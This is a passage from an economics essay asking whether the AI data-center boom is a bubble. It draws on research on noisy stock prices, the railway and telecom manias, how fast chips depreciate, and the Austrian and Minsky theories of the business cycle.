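Learning from prices is usually sensible. When managers announce a takeover and their company's share price falls, they may be right to reconsider. They know their own company better than any trader does, but traders collectively may know more about the target or the industry. But prices also move for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects, and managers cannot always tell the difference. Bond and colleagues note that even fully rational managers can make bad decisions as a result.

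Stein's model does not include this possibility, because its managers always know the true value. In the earlier example, managers who trusted the market would think the $8 billion data center was worth $16 billion. They would build it even if they had long horizons, plenty of cash and no plan to sell shares.

*Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues, 2019) found evidence of such mistakes among American companies between 1996 and 2011. When investors withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund may have to sell shares, which can push their prices down even if nothing is wrong with the companies. The study examined what happened to a company when such withdrawals depressed its competitors' share prices. A fall of this kind should not directly affect the company's ability to raise money or its shareholders' wealth, especially after adjusting for the company's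 own share price. But managers might take it as a sign of weak demand.

After a typical fall of this kind (one standard deviation), companies cut investment by 4.3% of its average level. Dessaint and colleagues estimate the total reduction at about $29 billion a year. Companies with several divisions cut spending most in the divisions whose competitors' shares had fallen, so a company-wide problem is unlikely to be the cause. The results also held after adjusting for changes in financing conditions and managers' incentives.

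The study examined falling prices, so it is only indirect evidence about bubbles. If managers misread rising prices in the same way, a hyperscaler could take the soaring valuations of AI developers as proof of future demand and build too many data centers, even if it paid for them with its own profits rather than by selling overpriced shares.

### When a bubble pays for something useful

An investment that loses money for its owners can still benefit society. Inventors rarely collect the whole value of their inventions, because other people copy, learn from and build on their work. If the data center worth $8 billion to its owners also brought $5 billion of benefits to other people, it would be worth $13 billion to society and cost only $10 billion. A correctly valued company with long-sighted managers would still not build it. Investors therefore tend to fund too little innovation, and a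 bubble could make up some of the shortfall at the expense of shareholders who overpay.

The economist and venture capitalist William Janeway judges a bubble by whether it funds new technology or only trading in existing assets, and by whether credit is making it larger. As MIT Sloan Management Review summarizes his view, good bubbles fund innovation without borrowed money. The economist Carlota Perez argues in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* that speculation pays for the infrastructure of a new technology, and that the technology spreads through the rest of the economy after a crash.

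Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf reported in 2013 that American startups that first raised venture money when funding was plentiful were less likely to reach the stock market. Those that did were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which later patents cited more often. Plentiful money seems to have encouraged investors to back riskier and more original ideas, not simply worse ones.

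*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) analyzes more than a million patents in 49 American industries during bubbles between 1962 and 2017, according to the Carlson School, the business school where Loualiche teaches. It compares share price movements with companies' sales, profits and productivity over up to five years. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices moved little, although their profits suffered.

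*How Speculation Affects the Market and Outcome-Based Values of Innovation* (2022) attributes both findings to disagreement about which companies will succeed. If each investor buys shares in the company they expect to win, the companies' combined value can exceed what the industry will ever earn. Some of an innovator's profit also comes at the expense of its competitors and adds no value for society as a whole. A bubble may therefore encourage several companies to chase the same customers, which does little to correct a shortage of innovation.

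Spillovers can also be harmful. If the data center trained a model that imposed $5 billion of expected harm on outsiders, its owners would lose only $2 billion, but society would lose $7 billion. The argument for productive bubbles works only if the benefits to outsiders are larger than the harms to them.

### Railways and fiber-optic cable

In the mid-1840s, British investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies. Buyers usually paid a small deposit and owed the rest in installments, so they could commit to paying far more than they had. In 1846, Parliament approved about 4,500 miles of line. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, while companies kept demanding installments to pay for construction. Many middle-class shareholders lost much of their savings.

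Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved, and some of the lines they did build duplicated each other. Still, the projects approved between 1844 and 1846 produced about 6,000 miles of railway, more than half the length of Britain's present network, which travelers and manufacturers used for generations. The manias also led to better disclosure. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, traces the modern prospectus to them and says it was meant to warn investors about risks to themselves, not to others.

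The telecom boom of the late 1990s relied more on debt. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. By the early 2000s most of the fiber was unused and the price of network capacity had collapsed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. Shareholders lost almost everything. Bondholders lost heavily, and so did equipment makers that had lent money to their customers.

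New owners bought the networks cheaply. Two Asian companies agreed to pay $250 million for a majority of Global Crossing, though one later withdrew and the other completed the purchase alone. Internet companies and their users benefited from cheap capacity for years afterward.

MIT Sloan Management Review counts the telecom boom as a good bubble by Janeway's standards, but the boom hardly meets the condition that bubbles should not rely on borrowing. It did less damage than the 2008 mortgage crisis, partly because bondholders could absorb their losses without bringing down the banking system.

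Later usefulness does not show that the money was well spent. Someone who buys a fiber network for a tenth of what it cost to build can profit from it even if building it was a poor use of materials and labor. If nobody needed the fiber until 2008, companies could have laid it in 2007 and used the workers for something else in the meantime. The boom helped society only if the benefits of having the fiber early, including whatever people invented because capacity was cheap, were worth more than those other uses.

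### How long AI chips stay useful

Unused fiber could still be useful when demand caught up. The glass lasts for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Railway tunnels and embankments last even longer. AI chips lose value much faster, even in storage, because newer chips do the same work for less money and with less electricity.

If the rent for a given amount of computing fell by 30% a year, a chip would earn 34% of its original rent after three years and 17% after five. A slump that left the chip idle for its first three years would destroy most of its value before demand returned. Its owner would retire it once the rent no longer covered electricity and maintenance, even if it still worked.

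The useful life of a chip also depends on how long the boom lasts. While computing power is scarce, customers will rent old chips for less demanding work, such as running smaller models. If companies have built too much capacity, customers can choose the newest chips, and the old ones lose value sooner.

Companies have disagreed about how long their servers will last. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. These estimates greatly affect profits. A company that spends $30 billion on chips records a cost of $5 billion a year if it spreads the expense over six years, and $10 billion if it spreads it over three. Slow depreciation is one way managers can report profits that exceed cash flow, as Polk and Sapienza explain. If companies overestimate how long their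 chips will last, investors may overvalue their shares, which makes it cheaper to finance more chips.

The building, the cooling system and especially the grid connection of a data center age slowly and can serve several generations of chips, much as old fiber serves new equipment. But computing equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI data center, so if a long slump followed, an AI boom would leave less of lasting use per dollar than the railway or telecom booms did. The strongest argument that an AI bubble could be productive is that discoveries made with the chips while they are new, and methods for training better models, remain useful after the chips are scrapped, including to people who never paid for the chips.

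## The Austrian account

While an overpriced share can mislead the managers of one company, an interest rate that is too low can mislead businesses everywhere, because they all use interest rates to compare money today with money later. The Austrian theory of the business cycle, which Ludwig von Mises proposed in 1912 and Friedrich Hayek developed in the 1930s, starts from this idea.

Wagner (1999), in *Austrian Cycle Theory*, traces the theory to two older ideas. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk pictured production as a series of stages, some close to the consumer, such as a factory that freeze-dries food, and others years away, such as a laboratory that studies crop genetics. Knut Wicksell distinguished the interest rate at which people can borrow from the natural rate. In the Austrian account, the natural rate is the one at which saving and investment would match without newly created credit.

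### From new credit to abandoned projects

When households decide to save more, interest rates fall and companies start longer projects. This causes no trouble, because the savers are buying less, which frees workers and materials for the projects. The Austrian cycle begins when banks lend more even though nobody has decided to save more.

1. Banks create credit. The central bank buys government debt with newly created reserves, which encourages commercial banks to lend. A bank makes a loan by adding new money to the borrower's account. To attract more borrowers, banks charge less, and the market rate falls below the natural rate.
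2. Companies start long projects, which look profitable at the lower rate. They hire workers away from businesses closer to the consumer.
3. Consumers keep spending. They have no new wish to save, and workers on the long projects spend their wages on ordinary goods. Fewer people now make those goods, so prices rise.
4. Resources run short. Higher prices let businesses close to the consumer pay more for labor, fuel and transport, which the long projects also need.
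5. Companies abandon projects. Banks can delay this by lending even more, but then prices rise faster. Newman (2026), in *The Austrian Theory of the Business Cycle*, a lecture at the Mises Institute, concludes that the boom must end in either a bust or runaway inflation.

### Why long projects react most

Discounting divides a payment by 1 plus the interest rate for each year of waiting, so a lower rate raises the value of distant payments most. The table shows what a future payment of $100 million is worth today at two interest rates.

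| Years until payment | Value at 8% | Value at 4% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $85.7m | $92.5m | 8% |
| 5 | $68.1m | $82.2m | 21% |
| 10 | $46.3m | $67.6m | 46% |
| 30 | $9.9m | $30.8m | 210% |

Suppose a project costs $55 million now and pays $100 million in ten years. At an interest rate of 8% it loses $8.7 million in today's money, and at 4% it gains $12.6 million. Any ten-year project with the same payment also goes from a loss to a gain if it costs between $46.3 million and $67.6 million. For two-year projects with that payment, the range is only $85.7 million to $92.5 million.

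A return to 8% would not usually be enough to stop a project halfway. With five years left, the payment would be worth $68.1 million, more than the whole project was meant to cost. The builder would give up only if the remaining costs rose sharply or the expected payment shrank.

Both happen in an example in Salerno's *Comment on Tullock's "Why Austrians Are Wrong About Depressions"*. A company finishes an iron mine during a boom. The businesses that would have used the ore then cut back because they cannot afford the labor and other inputs they need to use it. The price of ore falls while the mine's wages and fuel become more expensive. The owner closes a working mine because running it costs more than the ore brings in.

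### Why investors do not learn

Tullock (1987), in *Why the Austrians Are Wrong about Depressions*, asked why business people don't eventually recognize the pattern and stop being misled by it. Wagner shares this doubt, although he wants to rebuild the theory rather than abandon it. In Mises's day, economic statistics were poor and few people followed central banks closely. Now anyone can look up whether households are saving more or the central bank is buying bonds. Wagner thinks economists should reject any version of the theory in which investors cannot tell higher saving from central bank bond purchases.

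Garrison (1989), in *The Austrian Theory of the Business Cycle*, replies that investors may understand the boom and join it anyway. People sometimes join a chain letter they know will collapse, because those who join early can profit. This resembles Abreu and Brunnermeier's account of professionals who ride a bubble. This reasoning applies better to shares than to buildings, since an investor can sell a share in seconds but may need months to sell a half-built data center.

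Anthony Carilli and Gregory Dempster gave a different answer in 2001, comparing the boom to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rivals can each take a cheap loan to expand. If neither borrows, neither gains. If only one borrows, it gains $10 million and the other loses $10 million. If both borrow, they overbuild and lose $5 million each. Each does better by borrowing, whatever the other does, so both borrow and lose money even though they can foresee the loss.

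Others argue that a few mistaken investors are enough to cause a boom. According to *Austrian Business Cycle Theory in Light of Rational Expectations*, entrepreneurs differ, and cheap credit draws in those at the margin, who make the errors. Investors can also see that the central bank is lending cheaply, but to correct for it they would have to know the natural rate of interest, which public statistics don't show.

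These replies make it plausible that sensible people would join a credit boom. But two of the motives in them, the hope of selling in time and the fear of losing to a rival, could each cause too much investment even at a correct interest rate.

### Why a bust would cause general unemployment

Paul Krugman mocked the Austrian account as the "hangover theory" in a 1998 article for *Slate*, which the Mises Institute excerpts on its website. He accepted that investment booms get out of hand, but not that this explains recessions. He argued that because one person's spending is another's income, people who spend less on investment goods should spend more on consumer goods. Workers would then move from building sites to shops and consumer-goods factories. If that move causes mass unemployment, the boom should cause it too, because workers move in the opposite direction during a boom. He added that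 nearly every industry shrinks in a real recession, including those that make consumer goods.

Krugman instead argued that recessions happen when much of the private sector tries to hold more cash at once. The central bank can then supply that cash, so good workers need not be left idle just because earlier investments were bad.

*Austrian Business Cycle Theory*, a critique of the theory, makes a similar point with the example of a tax on one good that pays for purchases of another. Workers move to the favored industry, and move back if the government repeals the tax. It is hard to see why only the second move should cause a depression. Part of the answer may be that in a boom, new employers hire workers away from existing jobs, whereas in a bust, workers lose their jobs before anyone else is ready to hire them.

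Tullock expected only minor, temporary unemployment, and thought measured output would end up higher because the country would have more factories. Salerno answers that many of those factories are useless without labor and materials that have become too expensive. The country has wasted capital that could have made its workers more productive, so output and wages fall. This explains why people are poorer after a bust, but it doesn't explain the high unemployment.

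In a reply to Krugman, *Paul Krugman on the Austrian Theory of the Business Cycle*, Garrison concedes that the theory explains unsustainable booms, not depressions as such. His 1989 article attributes much of the damage in a long slump to a "secondary depression", in which falling incomes and falling spending reinforce each other, as in other schools' theories. This position is reasonable, but it means Krugman could be right about how to treat a recession even if the Austrians are right about how the preceding boom went wrong. Krugman later used a variant of the theory to explain the 2001 recession, as Marginal Revolution's *Krugman has a Hangover* (2005) points out.

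### Measuring the natural rate

Nobody can observe the natural rate, because it is the rate that would exist if banks had not created new credit. Piero Sraffa raised a deeper problem in 1932, which is that an economy outside equilibrium could have as many natural rates as it has goods. If people lent goods instead of money, a loan of wheat might earn 5% and a loan of cotton 10%, depending on how each price was changing. It is unclear which of these rates a bank should match.

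Central banks estimate a related rate, often called r-star. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York defines it as the short-term interest rate, after inflation, consistent with full employment and stable prices. It differs somewhat from the Austrian concept because a rate could keep consumer prices stable while new credit still drew too many resources into long projects, as Austrians believe happened in the 1920s.

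James Keeler tested the theory in 2001 without estimating the natural rate directly. Using quarterly data on eight American business cycles, he examined how interest rates at different maturities and the use of resources changed after monetary shocks. He found that the shocks changed relative prices and that output rose and later fell back, as the theory predicts. But several other theories also predict that easy money raises output for a while. The Austrian theory differs in predicting which stages of production grow. Robert Lester and Jonathan Wolff tested this prediction in 2013 with American data on output and prices by stage, and found little support for it.

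### Austrian economists on the AI boom

Several Austrian-school writers think cheap credit has distorted AI investment. Mises Wire's *The Real Threat Is Artificial Credit, Not Artificial Intelligence* blames the near-zero interest rates that the Federal Reserve set after 2008 and again in 2020. It argues that AI projects are especially exposed because they have high upfront costs and may take years to pay off.

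Earle (2026) gives a more careful version in *Artificial Intelligence, Real Misallocation*. He believes the boom contains "both real innovation and a large malinvestment component". In his view, years of nearly free money led entrepreneurs to think the economy had more savings for long projects than it did. He worries less about share prices than about equipment that arrives "in the wrong proportions and at the wrong times", such as chips that wait years for a grid connection.

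In Kitco News' *AI borrowed $400 billion this year* (2026), Mark Thornton of the Mises Institute compares data centers to record-breaking skyscrapers, which he says developers tend to start near the top of a credit boom. Another Austrian account, the Property and Freedom Society's *The False Boom* (2026), is more tentative. It notes that the technology companies are all making the same bet at once, which is what a cluster of errors would look like, but leaves open whether there is enough real demand to justify the bet.

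### Interest rates during the boom

The Mises Wire article also claims that interest rates under modern banking keep falling as a new technology takes off. With AI, rates rose instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the Fed's fastest series of rate rises in four decades. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the real interest rate, calculated by subtracting recent inflation from the Fed's rate.

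| Period | Fed's target range | After inflation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 – March 2022 | 0–0.25% | About zero, then far below |
| July 2023 – September 2024 | 5.25–5.5% | About 2–3% |
| December 2025 – September 2026 | 3.5–3.75% | Below 1% |
| Since September 16, 2026 | 3.75–4% | Below 0.5% |

In 2023, a company with spare cash could earn more than 5% on short-term government debt with almost no risk, so low safe returns don't explain why some companies built data centers instead. Earle's answer is that the boom grew out of the earlier years of low interest rates. Those years may well have enriched the technology companies and venture funds that later paid for it. But in the Austrian theory, a low rate misleads companies when they decide whether to build, and companies made most of these decisions after rates had risen.

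The theory fits 2026 better. Earle cites a New York Fed model that put the natural rate for the year at about 2% after inflation. In December 2025, New York Fed President John Williams judged that policy had moved from modestly restrictive toward neutral, and he expected inflation of 2.5% in 2026 (investingLive, *Fed's Williams*, 2025). By November 2026, inflation was about 3.5% (Duprey, *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat*, 2026). After inflation, the Fed's rate was then more than 1.5 percentage points below the model's natural rate.

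The Fed had already started to respond. On September 16 its rate-setting committee voted 12–0 (Federal Reserve, 2026) for the first rate rise in three years. Thornton agreed with Fed Chair Kevin Warsh that this was not really tightening, since the new rate was barely above inflation. In October the committee left the rate unchanged, though two of its 12 members wanted another rise (Xinhua, *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections*, 2026). In late November, markets expected a rise on December 9.

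AI companies borrow at rates much higher than the Fed's. Kitco News' *Economist who called the 2008 crash says the AI bubble has* (2026) describes bonds for a data center in Georgia that yielded about 7.23%, when the US government paid roughly 4.7% to borrow for ten years. Lenders were charging for risk, though nobody knows what they would have charged if the Fed had set a higher rate.

A central bank's rate can also fall below the natural rate without being cut. In Wicksell's version of the theory, as Wagner explains, an invention can make investment more profitable, which raises the natural rate while banks keep charging the old rate. If AI has done this, the boom began with a real opportunity and cheap credit made it too big. This explanation fits the timing of the AI boom better than one that begins with the Fed.

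### Cash, shortages and houses

The source of the money fits the Austrian account poorly. Profit that a company keeps instead of paying to shareholders is a form of saving, so the hyperscalers needed no new bank credit for the construction they funded from their own cash flow. Thornton himself says these companies have cut their traditional spending to put cash into AI. In the theory's terms, that is closer to genuine saving than to a credit boom.

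Borrowing creates new money when a bank makes a loan, but not when a pension fund buys a data-center bond with money that already exists. Steve Keen, an economist outside the Austrian school, told Kitco News that new borrowing funded spending worth only about 4–6% of American GDP, compared with a peak of 15.4% in 2006. His data ended in early 2025, before much of the borrowing for AI took place.

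A defender of the Austrian account could reply that earlier credit inflated the profits the hyperscalers are now spending. That may be partly true, but almost any money in the economy can be traced back to a loan, so the same argument would apply equally well to every boom.

The shortages look more like what the theory predicts. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency said that delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging (the assembly of processors and memory into finished units) and power equipment were limiting data-center growth. A company that has chips but no electricity to run them is in a similar position to Mises's builder, who ran short of bricks. According to Duprey, Williams named demand from AI investment as one of three causes of inflation, and further growth could raise semiconductor prices in particular.

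Any sudden rise in demand can cause shortages, though, even if the demand is fully justified. The power shortage is also hard to blame on low interest rates. A power plant earns money for decades and a chip for only a few years, so cheap credit should make power plants more attractive relative to chips. Cheap credit alone would tend to produce too many power plants for the number of chips, but slow permitting may have prevented that surplus.

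Housing is the clearest evidence against cheap credit as the main cause. Houses last for decades and most buyers borrow, so a credit boom should lift homebuilding, as it did before 2008, along with data center construction. Williams instead describes a "two-track" economy in which AI investment and spending by wealthier households support growth while homebuilding and other construction have weakened. AI companies seem to be outbidding other builders for capital and labor.

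Garrison's 1989 article offers a possible defense. The effect of new money depends on where it enters the economy, so if a central bank created money only by buying mortgages, housing would benefit most. New credit could likewise flow mainly to AI. But this doesn't explain why lenders and investors prefer AI to houses, and the obvious reason is that they expect AI to earn more.

Rivalry could also cause overbuilding without any mistake by the Fed. *The AI investment race*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. In the model, they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or around three times if demand responds less to lower prices. In *AI-carus* (2026), Luci Ellis, chief economist at the Australian bank Westpac, likewise points to hype, competition and fear of missing out. Cheap credit would make such a race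 cost society more, because each company could afford to invest more.

The discounting in the Austrian theory applies to any false cost of capital, including one caused by stock prices. In the earlier example based on Stein's model, overpriced shares led managers with short horizons to use a hurdle rate of 4.8% instead of 10%. At the lower rate, they would value a $100 million payment due in ten years at $62.6 million rather than $38.6 million. An overvalued AI developer could therefore take on long projects that it should reject, even if the Fed had set interest rates correctly.

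## The Minsky account and how it differs

Austrian economists focus on what companies build in a boom, while the American economist Hyman Minsky focused on how they pay for it. Even a data center that attracts every customer its builder hoped for can bankrupt the builder if the loans come due before the income arrives. According to Minsky's financial instability hypothesis, calm years encourage lenders and borrowers to accept more debt for a given income, until an ordinary disappointment can cause a crisis.

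*The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) condenses the idea into two "theorems", which it does not prove. The first is that an economy is stable under some ways of financing companies and unstable under others. The second is that long prosperity moves an economy from the stable ways to the unstable ones, without any outside shock.

### One debt, three types of borrower

Minsky sorted borrowers by comparing the cash from their operations with the payments due on their debts. A hedge borrower can pay both interest and principal from income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but must borrow again to repay the principal. A Ponzi borrower cannot even pay the interest without borrowing more or selling assets.

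Suppose a data-center company owes $100 million and must repay $5 million of it this year. At a 6% rate it also owes $6 million in interest, so $11 million is due. At 9% the total is $14 million. The table shows how the company's type depends on its income after running costs.

| Income | At 6% interest | At 9% interest |
|---|---|---|
| $15m | Hedge, $4m to spare | Hedge, $1m to spare |
| $12m | Hedge, $1m to spare | Speculative, borrows $2m |
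| $8m | Speculative, borrows $3m | Ponzi, borrows $6m |
| $5m | Ponzi, borrows $6m | Ponzi, borrows $9m |

With an income of $12 million, the company starts as a hedge borrower. If its interest rate rises to 9%, it becomes speculative. If falling rents for computing power then cut its income to $8 million, it becomes a Ponzi borrower, even though it has taken on no new projects. If lenders covered the shortfall every year and let the company postpone all repayment, it would owe about $115 million after ten years.

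A rise in interest rates affects the company only if its loan has a floating rate or it has to refinance. A hedge borrower with a fixed rate can ignore the credit markets until the loan ends, while a speculative borrower needs willing lenders every year. Janeway (2026), in *Keynes, Minsky, and Me*, quotes the venture capitalist Fred Adler on the advantage of not needing lenders: "corporate happiness is positive cash flow."

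Ponzi finance need not involve fraud or even bad judgment. A company that is still building a data center owes interest and has no income from it, but may become a hedge borrower after it opens. Most banks are speculative borrowers, because they could not repay all their depositors out of income. (Minsky's paper calls them "typically hedge units", which contradicts his own definition and is probably a slip.)

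### How calm turns into crisis

Minsky described a loan negotiation as a meeting between an enthusiastic business owner and a skeptical banker. For example, soon after a crash, the banker might refuse a loan unless the company expected to earn $15 million a year. After several such borrowers have paid on time, $12 million might seem enough for the same loan. After several more good years, the banker might accept $8 million, trusting that the company can refinance.

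This can happen without euphoria. Van Den Hauwe (2016), in *Understanding Financial Instability*, cites the economist Jan Kregel's argument that lenders are responding rationally to evidence, since borrowers have been repaying. But repayment during a boom is weak evidence of repayment in a slump.

A boom also produces some of the income that seems to justify it. Minsky used an equation in which total profits equal investment plus the government deficit. In a simple example, workers spend all their wages and owners save all their profits. Companies pay $800 billion in wages and buy $200 billion of equipment from one another. The workers' spending returns the $800 billion to companies, so total sales are $1,000 billion and profits after wages are $200 billion. If the government also runs a $50 billion deficit, profits rise to $250 billion.

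Borrowers repay past loans out of profits that depend on current investment, and companies invest now because they expect more investment later. If investment merely stops growing, borrowers who were counting on growth will not earn enough to repay their loans.

Minsky gave particular attention to central banks fighting inflation in economies with many speculative borrowers. Higher interest rates turn speculative borrowers into Ponzi borrowers and quickly wipe out the net worth of existing Ponzi borrowers. Companies short of cash sell assets, and asset prices may collapse. Van Den Hauwe notes that a crisis can also begin because incomes disappoint or because people want to hold more cash.

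Forced sales spread the damage to other borrowers. A lender with a $100 million claim on a data center worth $130 million faces little risk. If failing companies sell similar data centers cheaply and its value falls to $95 million, the lender may refuse to refinance, even if the owner has kept all its customers. Economists use the term "debt deflation" for a cycle in which falling prices and incomes make debts harder to repay, and attempts to repay them push prices down further.

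Janeway points out that Minsky described a process, although the press often calls the start of a crisis a "Minsky moment". By 2006, two years before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, some borrowers in company buyouts could choose to pay interest with more debt instead of cash. Such payment-in-kind loans are a visible sign of Ponzi finance because the lender has agreed in advance to let the borrower cover interest with new debt.

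The economic historian Charles Kindleberger drew on Minsky's work in his 1978 book *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*. Popular accounts divide the pattern into five stages, which Wu (2025), in *Caution and Opportunity*, credits to Minsky himself:

1. Displacement: an invention or other event creates new opportunities for profit.
2. Boom: investment and prices rise.
3. Euphoria: buyers stop paying much attention to fundamental value.
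4. Profit-taking: some early investors sell.
5. Panic: many investors try to sell at once.

The release of ChatGPT is an obvious candidate for the displacement in AI. But the stages are easier to identify in hindsight, and many booms do not end in a panic.

### Looking for the drift in company accounts

Minsky's categories depend on cash flows, so economists can look for them in company accounts. Davis, de Souza and Hernandez (2017), in *An empirical analysis of Minsky regimes in the US economy*, classified listed nonfinancial American companies for each year from 1970 to 2014. They subtracted interest and the principal due that year from each company's cash inflows, excluding new loans and share sales.

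The share of Ponzi companies rose from 10.8% in 1970 to a peak of 36.1% in 2002 and was 31.6% in 2014. The increase occurred across most industries, so the growth of the technology sector does not explain it. Among the smallest quarter of companies by assets, the share rose from 20.7% to 74%, while the mix among the largest companies changed little. Hedge and speculative companies always held at least 90.6% of total assets.

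This is only partly the drift that Minsky described. The share of hedge companies stayed near a quarter throughout, and small companies were increasingly Ponzi when they joined the stock market, instead of becoming so later. Most small Ponzi companies were classed that way because their operations lost money, not because they had heavy debts. A loss-making AI developer with one small loan would also count as Ponzi, although its shareholders, not its lenders, would bear most of the loss if it failed. The label is therefore a poor guide to lenders' risk unless the size of the debt is also known.

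*The evolution of Minsky regimes in the U.S. nonfinancial corporate sector* (Davis, 2025) also found almost no connection between the business cycle and a company's chance of being a Ponzi company. The effect of a typical fall in economic growth (one standard deviation) was 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 17.5%. Davis and colleagues suggest that Minsky's process may take decades, as rules and lending customs change. That is possible, but 45 years of data may not cover even one complete cycle, and a theory with such a long cycle is hard to refute.

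Their data would also miss much of the borrowing for AI, because special-purpose vehicles and many neoclouds and developers are not listed companies.

The link between calm and later crises has stronger support. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from history*, examined stock market volatility and financial crises in 60 countries over up to 211 years. Long periods of below-trend volatility made a banking crisis more likely, and credit built up excessively during them, though the level of volatility did not predict crises. In an LSE blog summary, they report that the effect of low volatility was especially strong when the calm lasted at least five years. The effect was much weaker in the decades after the Second World War, when governments regulated finance tightly.

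Minsky's hypothesis predicts this result, although the study had no data on the terms of individual loans. The result could also be consistent with the Austrian theory, if cheap credit causes both the calm and the borrowing.

### Two objections to the drift

Critics have asked why professional lenders would keep forgetting the last crisis. Berger and Udell (2003), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, suggest that loan officers get worse at recognizing bad loans as the last wave of losses recedes. Officers who remember those losses get out of practice, and newer ones have never experienced any. Managers and outside investors may also become less able to monitor loan officers. This is plausible because crises are rare. In the LSE summary, Danielsson and colleagues put the average gap between banking crises in a developed country at 35 years,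 about the length of a career.

Van Den Hauwe also takes a more technical objection from the economists Marc Lavoie and Mario Seccareccia, who argue that Minsky never showed why debt should rise faster than profits across a whole economy. By Minsky's own equation, if companies borrow and invest another $50 billion, total profits also rise by $50 billion, so a boom could leave companies' finances stronger.

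But the profits and the debts may belong to different companies. When a neocloud borrows to buy chips, it takes on the debt and the chip maker earns the profit. The industry's combined accounts could look healthy while the neocloud's margin of safety disappears. This argument supports Minsky's hypothesis for particular groups of borrowers, but it weakens the claim that prosperity makes the whole economy fragile.

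### The two accounts side by side

| | Austrian account | Minsky's account |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Central banks and bank credit hold the interest rate below the natural rate | Private lenders and borrowers relax their standards after years of success |
| What is wrong in the boom | The mix of capital goods | The structure of debts: too much is due, or too soon, for the income behind it |
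| What triggers the bust | Shortages and rising costs, or an end to credit growth | Higher interest rates, disappointing income or a rush for cash, followed by forced sales |
| Remedy | Let unsound projects close, so that their workers and materials can move elsewhere | Government deficits to support profits, and central bank loans to stop forced sales |

Van Den Hauwe, writing from the perspective of the Austrian school, argues that Minsky misidentified the cause because his theory does not distinguish investment funded by saving from investment funded by new credit. He adds that anyone who offers an explanation based on confidence must also explain why confidence changes. The idea that lenders learn from recent repayments is a partial answer.

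He also quotes Axel Leijonhufvud, an economist who thought each account supplied what the other lacked. On this view, the Fed kept interest rates too low before 2008, as Austrians say, but Mises and Hayek said little about how the quality of lending then deteriorated. Both diagnoses can be true of the same boom, since a low interest rate could lead companies into the wrong projects while lenders became careless about who was paying for them.

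The remedies are harder to combine. Rescuing every borrower keeps labor and materials in projects that should close, while letting every borrower fail can close sound projects that needed refinancing at a bad time. Minsky acknowledged that his remedy also makes lenders willing to finance more debt, because they come to expect a rescue. Austrians see this as a reason to distrust the remedy, and many would abolish central banks.

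### Different predictions for AI

The accounts differ most clearly on companies that borrow little. Suppose a hyperscaler uses its profits to build ten data centers and four sit idle for lack of electricity. Its shareholders lose money, but it has no loan to default on, so Minsky's account gives little reason to expect a financial crisis. On the Austrian account, an artificially low interest rate could still have caused the waste, because a company spending its own cash compares a data center with what the money could earn elsewhere, and a low rate makes the alternatives look worse.

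Suppose that all ten data centers are full and useful, but their owners paid for them with three-year loans that would take ten years of income to repay. There may be no malinvestment, but Minsky's account still predicts trouble if lenders hesitate to refinance the loans when they come due, because the margin of safety depends on when the owners must pay as well as on customer demand.

In Minsky's account, the danger can grow while the technology improves. Early investors in AI developers mostly bought shares. If a developer failed, they lost their stakes, but no bank went unpaid, as Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era* points out. Minsky thought companies were more likely to be hedge borrowers when shares supplied more of their funding, so funding the same data center with loans instead of shares makes it more fragile.

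In *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash*, L. Randall Wray, a former student of Minsky, expects a crash and points to off-balance-sheet vehicles, payment-in-kind loans, circular deals and chips that soon become obsolete. He concedes that none of the recent crises "has really been about financing investment". The 2008 crisis grew out of home mortgages, whereas a crisis over loans for chips and data centers would fit Minsky's original theory better. Wray also accepts that some of the largest technology companies have substantial income, and he does not estimate how much AI debt is owed by borrowers who cannot pay. Without that estimate, his list shows how a crisis could happen more than how likely one is.

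### Data that could tell them apart

The original terms of loans would be the most useful evidence for Minsky's account. If the account is correct, the ratio of expected income to required payments should fall from year to year while defaults remain rare. More borrowers should also be allowed to postpone principal or pay interest with new debt. Growth in total AI lending would not be enough evidence, since income could be growing as fast.

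In August 2026, six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, said they were working together to lend $500 billion to Nvidia's customers, who had struggled to get financing for chips and data centers. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) treats the plan as an admission that spending plans have outgrown ordinary finance. The plan's size does not show whether lenders are relaxing their standards, as Minsky described, or whether earlier lenders were too cautious about an unfamiliar kind of collateral.

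Even thin margins would not prove that a period of calm had caused them. Large-scale lending for AI is so recent that lenders have had little time to become complacent about it, though they may have carried over confidence from other loans. They may also care less about risks they can pass on. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) reports that lenders are dividing up data-center debt and selling it to other investors. According to Van Den Hauwe, Kregel blamed the 2008 crisis on a similar system rather than on Minsky's gradual process.

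The best test of the Austrian account would come from companies that paid for data centers with their own cash. If those data centers stood idle as often as the ones built with borrowed money, loose lending could not be the main explanation. If the account is right, the idle equipment should also show a particular imbalance, such as chips without power. Long projects in other industries should have expanded too when interest rates were low, unless something else held them back. The weakness of homebuilding already counts against this last prediction.

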